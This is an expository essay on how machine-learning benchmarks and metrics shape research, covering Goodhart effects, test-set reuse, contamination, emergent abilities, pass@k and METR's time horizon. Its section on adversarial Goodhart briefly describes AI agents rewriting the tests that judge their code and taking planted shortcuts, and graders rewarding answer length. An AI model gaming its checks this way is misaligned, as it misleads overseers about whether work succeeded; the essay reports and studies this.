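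The Papers with Code records that Blagec and colleagues analysed evidently missed some of the metrics that papers reported. Marie and colleagues found translation error rate alongside BLEU in translation papers, especially in earlier years, but it was absent from those records. The figure of 77.2% for datasets with a single metric is therefore probably too high.

### What researchers think of benchmark gains

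Researchers don't seem to value benchmarks as highly as their papers suggest. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people working on natural language processing about their own opinions and how they thought others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed benchmarks were useful, and underestimated support for linguistic structure and for work with other disciplines.

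Such a misunderstanding could keep researchers chasing scores even if few of them favour it. An author who expects reviewers to want a record score will try to get one, and reviewers who see mostly record scores will conclude that the field wants them. The survey didn't test this mechanism, but interviews are consistent with it. For the researchers interviewed in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a benchmark improvement was the only kind of result that needed no further justification to reviewers. Some thought this encouraged people to look for tricks that raise scores rather than study how models work. Participants from industry were more inclined to question the benchmarks, and one said that most academic benchmarks "are not real tasks".

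### How to design a metric that attracts work

If researchers follow metrics, someone who wants more work on a neglected problem can try creating a metric for it. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who helped create MMLU, recommends summarising performance in as few numbers as possible, ideally one, because people can't keep a dozen in mind. The scale should have a clear floor and ceiling, so that outsiders can tell how good a score is and researchers can see room to improve. MMLU meets both conditions because it reports accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25% and a perfect system gets 100%.

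To keep barriers to entry low, a benchmark's software should be easy to run, the test should not require expertise in several areas at once, and scoring should not need human judges. Starting scores should also be low, because researchers who see 90% will assume little remains to be done. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise removing the parts of a test that current systems already solve. They also want the first paper to show that a new method can raise the score, which reassures other researchers that progress is possible, though difficult.

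A benchmark can fail because a single condition isn't met. If success depends on six conditions and each has an independent 80% chance of being met, all six will be met only about a quarter of the time. This part of the advice is based on experience with successful benchmarks, not on a comparison with similar ones that failed, so we can't tell from it how much any single rule contributes.

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend tests large enough to detect an improvement of 1%, which they say usually takes at least a few thousand examples. If two systems are near 80% accuracy and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a one-point gap becomes statistically significant at about 6,100 examples. A few thousand is too few in this case, but MMLU, with 14,042 questions, is large enough.

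Reducing performance to one number conflicts with calls, cited by Koch and colleagues, for researchers to also report fairness, energy use and model size. HELM, a benchmark for language models that Stanford researchers released in 2022, reports accuracy alongside qualities such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness and fairness. Averaging such qualities can hide what a user needs to know. For example, a model that scores 90 on accuracy and 50 on robustness averages 70, while one that scores 75 and 70 averages 72.5, but a user whose inputs are always clean would do better with the first.

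A single number helps a benchmark become widely used, but separate scores are more useful to someone choosing a system. Designers can publish both, as the computer hardware group SPEC did with its overall speed figure and its results for each program. Researchers will probably still compete on the overall figure, though, so its weighting still determines which improvements earn the most credit.

*Position*, by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, proposes a way to attract work without a new score. Researchers would state an idea about how a system works, derive a pattern that should then appear in real models, and design an experiment to look for it. For example, mixup trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. If it works as intended, the model's output should change roughly in proportion as the blend shifts from one example to the other. Reviewers would judge the paper on whether that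 pattern appears, not on whether mixup tops a leaderboard. This would make small experiments more valuable, but reviewers would have to use more of the judgement that shared scores had partly replaced.

### Which new metrics caught on?

The speech recognition tests of the 1980s, which more teams joined in their second year, show that a metric can help draw researchers to a neglected problem. But DARPA also offered money and transcribed recordings, and ImageNet came with labelled training images that would have been useful even without the competition. In both cases, taking part gave researchers something they needed for their own work.

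Most of the 108 translation metrics offered less. A researcher who adopted one gained a more accurate measure but could no longer easily compare results with earlier papers, and had little reason to expect others to choose the same metric. SacreBLEU, a program released in 2018 that standardises how researchers calculate BLEU, required a much smaller change. Its use grew steadily but was still far from universal by 2020. Uptake has also been weak for tests of hallucination, in which language models confidently state falsehoods.

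Researchers may keep using an old benchmark even after its faults are known. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers methods for data made of linked items, such as networks of web pages, and finds that old datasets with known problems are still gaining popularity. In 57.3% of the papers that use a dataset called Cornell, every other type of method reported does worse than the best known result from a simple neural network that ignores the links. This makes Cornell a doubtful test of whether methods are getting better at using links.

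Conferences have tried to encourage alternatives by rewarding the people who build them. NeurIPS, for example, created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that such incentives will be enough to diversify the datasets in use, because a small number of wealthy institutions introduced most of the popular ones. They recommend substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to create high-quality datasets. That would widen the supply, but the low use of existing datasets suggests that new ones also need a way to attract users.

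### Do popular metrics lead research or follow it?

A metric may become popular because it fits interests that researchers already had. Hendrycks and Woodside advise designers to work in a research area, listen to its members and collect the phrases they use for a vague concept before turning that concept into a test. A benchmark built this way has an audience from the start, so some later papers on the subject might have been written anyway, using a different test.

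The popularity of a model type could also drive both the choice of datasets and the topics of papers. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* argues that model types, such as deep learning, guide and organise what researchers do. Researchers committed to deep learning would tend to test on large datasets and write more papers about large networks. The use of large datasets and the number of such papers would then rise together even if the datasets had no influence on what researchers wrote about.

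The publication studies can't separate these explanations. Koch and colleagues raise the possibility that institutions behind popular datasets shape the research agenda, but say that testing this is beyond their study's scope. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) studies stated values on a larger scale, but leaves for later work whether those values correlate with funding or citations.

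Machine translation is harder to explain by researchers' existing interests alone. Researchers presumably wanted better translations throughout the decade, and some of them were proposing about ten new metrics a year, yet papers came to rely on BLEU even more. Convention clearly had a strong influence on how they measured quality. To find out whether BLEU also changed which translation methods they developed, one would need to find cases where BLEU and human judges favoured different methods, then count how many later papers pursued each.

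The closure of Papers with Code may allow a more direct test of whether public rankings draw work towards particular datasets. Its tables disappeared because its host shut it down, not because researchers had lost interest in the problems they covered. If rankings do have this effect, the concentration of work on those datasets should have slowed or reversed after mid-2025 in areas that relied on the site, compared with areas that kept their own leaderboards.

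## Does competing on the same test make its scores meaningless?

When many teams spend years trying to raise their scores on the same test, some of the increase may come from fitting the test rather than from better systems. Goodhart's law predicts this, but it doesn't predict how large the distortion will be or whether the best system will still rank first. Both depend on how the score diverges from the goal.

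### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score measures the goal imperfectly, because the top scorers are then likely to be lucky as well as good. Suppose the true accuracies of competing systems are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a test of 500 items adds a chance error of 1.8 points. On average, only 2² / (2² + 1.8²), or 55%, of a system's lead over the average is real, so a system that scores 85% probably has a true accuracy of about 82.8%. With 10,000 items, 96% of the lead would be real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart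 to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can be used to correct for it, as in this example.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at the extremes. ImageNet may have reached this point by 2020. Each photograph has one official label, although *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the official labels and on a new set. Among the lower-scoring half of the models, the two accuracies rose closely together. The relationship weakened among the best models, several of which agreed with the new labels more than the official labels did. A model at that level can raise its official score by learning the labellers' mistakes.

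Causal Goodhart occurs when a score is correlated with a goal but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader trained on examples may learn to reward length itself. Picking the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better.

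In adversarial Goodhart, a competitor or the system under test deliberately manipulates the measure. For example, an agent might rewrite the tests that decide whether its code works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak for such strategies but expected later ones to be capable of them. By August 2026, *BAITBENCH* (2026) was measuring how often agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks.

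El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm done by optimising a score depends on how often the score is wrong by a large amount. If large errors are rare enough, an extremely high score still mostly reflects real quality, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mainly from the errors, and further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful. Chance error on a long test is the milder case, since it almost never exceeds a few standard errors. A grader that accepts an empty answer is far more dangerous, because a system that finds the fault can get full marks without any ability.

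### How reusing a test set inflates scores

A test score is an unbiased estimate of how a system will perform on new items only if its developers built and chose the system without looking at the test results. In practice, researchers try a change, check the score and keep the change if the score rises. After enough rounds, the system may perform better on the test items than on new ones, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

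If 1,000 systems guess at random on 10,000 yes/no items, each should score 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best guesser should score about 51.6% by luck alone. On new items, it should score about 50%. A company that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from luck in the same way.

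This inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. A million guessers would raise the best score only to about 52.4%. The inflation grows much faster as the test shrinks. On a 100-item test, the best of 1,000 guessers should score about 66%.

A competitor can distort the scores more by combining the guesses. Suppose the competitor takes the same 1,000 guessers on 10,000 items, reverses every answer from those that scored below 50%, and has them all vote on each item. Each guesser now agrees with the test's answers slightly more often than not, and these small advantages add up. The vote should score about 60% on these items but still only 50% on new ones. In principle, checking 1,000 sets of answers against a test is enough to make its scores badly misleading.

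Ordinary research exploits a test less efficiently, and some tests are harder to exploit. With 1,000 possible classes instead of two, a random guess is right only 0.1% of the time, and the best of 1,000 guessers would gain about 0.1 points. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studies how developers tune a model's settings against validation data, found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of tuning runs. Neural networks were among the methods more prone to it.

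### What happened on fresh test data

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks to find out how much a decade of competition had distorted them. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Existing models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images.

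| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Increase in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |

The order of the models hardly changed on the new images. The model that had ranked first on ImageNet fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%. AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

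Chance can't explain the drops, because scores on the new sets are uncertain by only about one point either way. Recht and colleagues also consider adaptive overfitting unlikely, because it should have affected the newest models most, as they came after the most rounds of testing. Instead, every extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. They conclude that their images were slightly harder, even though they had tried to copy the original procedure. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracies matched the originals almost exactly.

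Comparing the drops in accuracy gives different answers depending on whether one counts points lost or the ratio of new to old error. The best CIFAR-10 model lost fewer points than the older random-features method, but its error rate nearly tripled while the older method's less than doubled. The stable ranking is stronger evidence, because models that had merely memorised quirks of the old test should have fallen behind on the new one.

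Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, allows a cleaner check. It splits each test set into a public part, used for a running leaderboard, and a private part, scored once to decide the winner. Because the split is normally random, neither part should be harder than the other, so a gap between the two scores suggests overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which drew 35,247 submissions, public and private scores were almost equal. Even among the top 10% of submissions, they differed by at most about one percentage point.

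Some overfitting probably occurred. In several contests, gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But on a test of 100,000 items, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues didn't analyse changes in rank, because near-ties can swap places by chance. Their study therefore supports the stability of scores more directly than the stability of rankings.

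Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had noticeably larger gaps. One had a faulty split, three had very few public or private items, and one had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these aside as outliers. But reuse should do the most harm on short tests, so the reassuring result applies mainly to long ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. MMLU meets that standard, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

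### Would another dataset have picked the same winners?

The new ImageNet test was a close copy of the old one, and a model could do well on both yet fail on other kinds of images. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. They left out ImageNet's classes. A program, rather than human labellers, selected web images whose captions resembled the dictionary definition of a class, which produced many wrong labels.

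They then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to the vision transformer, giving each the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative improvements also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. If researchers had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, they would probably have recognised the same designs as advances.

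The choice of designs may make the match look better than it is. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential designs, judging influence by availability in popular software collections. A design that won on ImageNet but failed elsewhere would have been less likely to become popular, and so to enter the study. The nine designs also cover about a decade of progress, which makes them easier to rank than this year's close rivals. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. They also note that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found that accuracy on several smaller and older datasets correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, but that the rankings matched less exactly.

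### When can rankings hold if scores do not?

A test can rank systems in the right order even when their scores are too low. Suppose 10% of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong at random. A system that is right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%.

When comparing systems, it can even be better to accept noisy labels. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a theoretical result that, with unreliable annotators, it is best to collect one label per item, spending the money saved on labelling more items. This doesn't work if the errors favour one system over another, as they do when a model learns the systematic mistakes in ImageNet's labels.

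In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Kaggle and the ImageNot studies, argues that benchmarks produce useful rankings even though their scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put the test sets online and used them millions of times, whereas statisticians would have kept them locked away.

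A reliable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which design to develop, but a hospital also needs to know whether the best system misses too many tumours. Salaudeen and Hardt similarly limit their claim to progress in model design, and warn against extending it to the use of scores as measures of what a model can do.

Hardt's essay also explains why rankings were easier to trust in the ImageNet era. Competitors trained on known data and solved a single task, and people could judge the answers better than the models could. Language models train on web text that evaluators can't fully inspect. Leaderboards combine their results on many tasks, so the ranking can depend on how they do it. On the hardest material, human evaluators may no longer be able to tell which answer is right.

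Replacing the test regularly doesn't necessarily help. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which keep adding items that current models get wrong. Researchers in Hardt's department have proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

### Contamination

Contamination can overturn a ranking because it helps some systems and not others. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64%, and ranks above a model that scores 62% without memorising any answers.

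Removing exact copies of test items from the training data isn't enough to keep test material out. *BAITBENCH* reviews earlier work in which filters that search for matching text missed paraphrased items. Test material can also enter indirectly, through training datasets derived from a benchmark.

Developers now use broader checks for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer's command line, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this covers only the material a team adds, so the underlying model's earlier training text could still contain test items.

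### Training on the test task

Developers can tailor a model to a test without training it on any of the test items. They might include thousands of multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated version, which trains a classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions and then keeps the 10% of the text that the classifier scores highest for training.

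Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't consider this cheating, since better preparation can make a model more useful. But it does make comparisons unfair when one model has prepared more than another. They studied 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models with equal amounts of training computation, they fitted the equation

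A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on training, c is the point at which models begin to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a check, they also took older models, gave practice to only one of two copies of each, and then trained both further.

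| Lead, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same copies after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone produced leads like those of the newer models. In both cases, no statistically significant lead remained once the models were equally prepared.

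Another experiment suggests that newer models' advantage on MMLU didn't come mainly from memorised answers. Researchers usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped under both procedures, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format.

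The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because practice on 600,000 problems presumably teaches mathematics as well as the style of a test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics, the extra training could have hidden this difference by teaching the older models the same material. The experiment shows that similar training can account for the newer models' lead, but it doesn't show that the lead was worthless to someone who wanted mathematics problems solved.

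### Do rankings agree after equal preparation?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied equal preparation to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks order the same way, minus the share they order differently. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

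Part of this agreement may reflect size, since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and larger models usually do better. Size can't explain the improvement, because agreement was much lower for the same models before the extra training. But with such a wide range of sizes, the results don't show whether the method can reliably rank models that perform similarly.

The method also changes what the score measures, from how good a model is to how good it can become with training. The new score matters to a company that plans to adapt a model for its own work, but a customer who will use the model unchanged still needs the ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their method as a complement to direct testing.

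Equal preparation normally requires a separate training set for every benchmark, and many benchmarks don't have one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces that training set with reinforcement learning during the test. This also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together, and it was more stable than ordinary training on a reasoning benchmark. Adapting a model during a test could itself cause overfitting, so the study repeated the comparison on held-out test sets and got consistent results. Both methods require permission to train the models, which outside evaluators often lack when a company keeps its model private.

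## How can the choice of metric change the apparent course of progress?

A metric can rank every system correctly and still give a false picture of how fast scores improve across model sizes or years. The same outputs can produce a flat line, a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on how researchers score them.

### Sudden jumps in ability

As language models grew, researchers reported that some abilities appeared all at once. For example, the smaller models in a family would score close to zero on adding four-digit numbers, while a larger one would do well. Researchers called such abilities emergent, meaning that the change was sharp and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The reports worried people who work on AI safety, since a dangerous ability might arrive the same way.

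In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that most of these jumps come from the metric. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, a 30-token answer is entirely right with probability p^30 and has 30(1 − p) wrong tokens on average.

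| Chance that a token is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, shows almost no ability in the first two rows and a great deal in the last. Counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement throughout.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the common finding that the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of adjustable parameters, c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens right is

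e^(−L(N/c)^α)

This formula has no threshold at any particular model size, but for a long answer the result stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Tests with few items make the climb look even more abrupt. A model with p = 0.80 gets a 30-token answer entirely right about once in 800 attempts, so it has an 88% chance of scoring exactly zero on a 100-item test.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test items, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly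 geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

Outsiders couldn't run most of the other models with claimed jumps, so the next test used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. By a standard score for abruptness, jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the jumps that a researcher had identified by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics too. With about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, the tasks also give some 88,000 combinations, a few of which could look like jumps by chance.

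Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. Networks that compress and rebuild small photographs make steadily smaller errors as they grow. But when the team counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every character in a sequence correctly. The team knew of no earlier report of abrupt abilities in vision models, so these cases are a good demonstration that a metric can create a jump by itself. They don't prove that every reported jump arose this way, and the team expressly leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities.

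### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models from scratch on English and Chinese text and compared each model's training loss with its scores on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and a Chinese examination test called C-Eval), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and only then began to rise. This pattern remained when they changed the metric.

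Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability assigned to the correct option showed the same loss threshold. The Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer (lower is better), improved earlier. But they argue that this early improvement isn't learning. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. The models in the experiment beat 0.75 only after the loss had fallen past the threshold.

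This matters for the earlier study because Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to smooth out the jumps in performance of Google's LaMDA models on four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues think only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than a model that spreads its confidence evenly across the possible answers. This reading depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so it's weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' own experiment.

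Nearly all the evidence for the threshold comes from three large training runs, since the 28 smaller models scored close to chance on those four tests. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues also did not try continuous metrics on GSM8K, where the metric should matter most because a model has to get several steps right. Scores past the threshold rose gradually. The results support the claim that weaker models' scores can fail to predict an ability, but give less support to the claim that the ability arrives suddenly.

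Chance during training can produce jumps as well. Developers start a network with random settings and show it examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Published curves usually show one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed.

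Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one network per size might well get scores of 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, which looks like a breakthrough at the fourth size. Averaging over many seeds would give 13.5%, 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, a steady rise. In the addition experiment, the share of runs above 20% accuracy grew fairly gradually with size, although no run succeeded below a minimum size.

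Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. So the gap between successful and failed networks was real, even though the size at which any single curve jumped was partly luck.

Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the team imitated separate training runs by resetting the last layer of the existing model Qwen2.5 and training it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 80 copies of the smallest version split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. The loss on the correct answers also split. But since guessing gets 25% on MMLU, much of this split must reflect whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models and found that models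 that know the same facts can differ in this skill.

A grammar test split the networks more clearly by what they had learned. The training examples turned statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, and they all fitted both the rule of English grammar and a rule that depends only on word order. On sentences where the rules disagree, most of the larger networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average of 80% would describe hardly any of them.

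### When the whole answer has to be right

A smooth curve is of little use to someone who needs a perfect answer, since a program with one wrong token may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short period. Both measurements are accurate, though a coach and a race official would want different ones.

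The smooth measurement is most useful for forecasting. If researchers can predict p for a larger model, they can calculate how often it will get 30 tokens right in a row. But long tasks magnify small errors in the prediction. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 300-step task 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% at 99% per step and 74% at 99.9%. The calculation also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which may not be true, since an early mistake can ruin every later step and a model that checks its work can repair some of its mistakes.

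The essay raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows the steps of many real tasks in advance. Even someone who could predict the loss of a model trained with ten times the computation might not know which new tasks it would solve. The essay also describes an experiment in which a continuous metric did not help. A network had to learn a parity problem, determining whether the number of ones among certain digits was odd or even, and its loss dropped as abruptly as its error rate. Only the internal weights on the relevant digits showed gradual progress, and researchers had to know which digits mattered before they could look for it.

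The jump in exact-match accuracy can therefore be real for a user. The dispute is about what it implies for the training process and for forecasts. Reporting both curves, with enough test items to distinguish 0.1% from zero, would give forecasters some warning and still show users how often the complete answer is right.

### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can change a curve as much as the scoring of a single answer. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

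pass@1 = p,  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,  pass^k = p^k

The choice of metric can make a weaker model look nearly perfect and a stronger one look unreliable. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@100 of over 99%, because the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a pass^8 of 43%, because pass^8 requires all eight attempts to succeed.

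To estimate both metrics, researchers make n attempts at a task and count c successes. The chance that k of these attempts, picked at random, include no success is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus this chance. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula above gives 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. For pass^k, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Researchers must calculate either metric separately for each task and then average the results.

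### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems raises pass@1, often by a lot. Whether it also appears to teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose that before training a model can solve 90 of 100 problems, each with a 10% chance per attempt, and that afterwards it can solve only 60 of them, each with a 90% chance. Training then raises pass@1 from 9% to 54% but lowers pass@100 from about 90% to about 60%.

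| Metric | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 9% | 54% |
| pass@10 | 59% | 60% |
| pass@100 | 90% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 0% | 26% |

The training looks like a sixfold gain when measured on one attempt, but like a loss from 11 attempts onwards. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this kind of crossing in real models. The trained models did better when the number of attempts was small, but their base models overtook them when it was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

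Critics answered that a large k can reward luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt and a pass@1000 of 63%. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave credit only when both the reasoning and the final number were correct, and reported that reinforcement learning then helped at large k too. This requires a grader that can judge reasoning, which is harder to check than a number. *ProRL* (2025), an Nvidia study, objected that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. After longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the starting model did not solve in any of the attempts allowed.

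Both sides can be right about their own experiments, since reinforcement learning may mainly improve reliability in short training runs and add new abilities in longer ones. No finite number of attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, because a problem it never solves in 1,000 attempts may have a success rate of one in 10,000.

### METR's time horizon

Pass rates have no natural unit, and a model that scores 60% on an easy benchmark may be less capable than one that scores 20% on a hard benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems partly to judge the risks of their acting autonomously, proposed measuring progress in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By this measure, the best models'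 horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

The method has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The model then makes six attempts at each task through a harness that gives it tools. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which has the form

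chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
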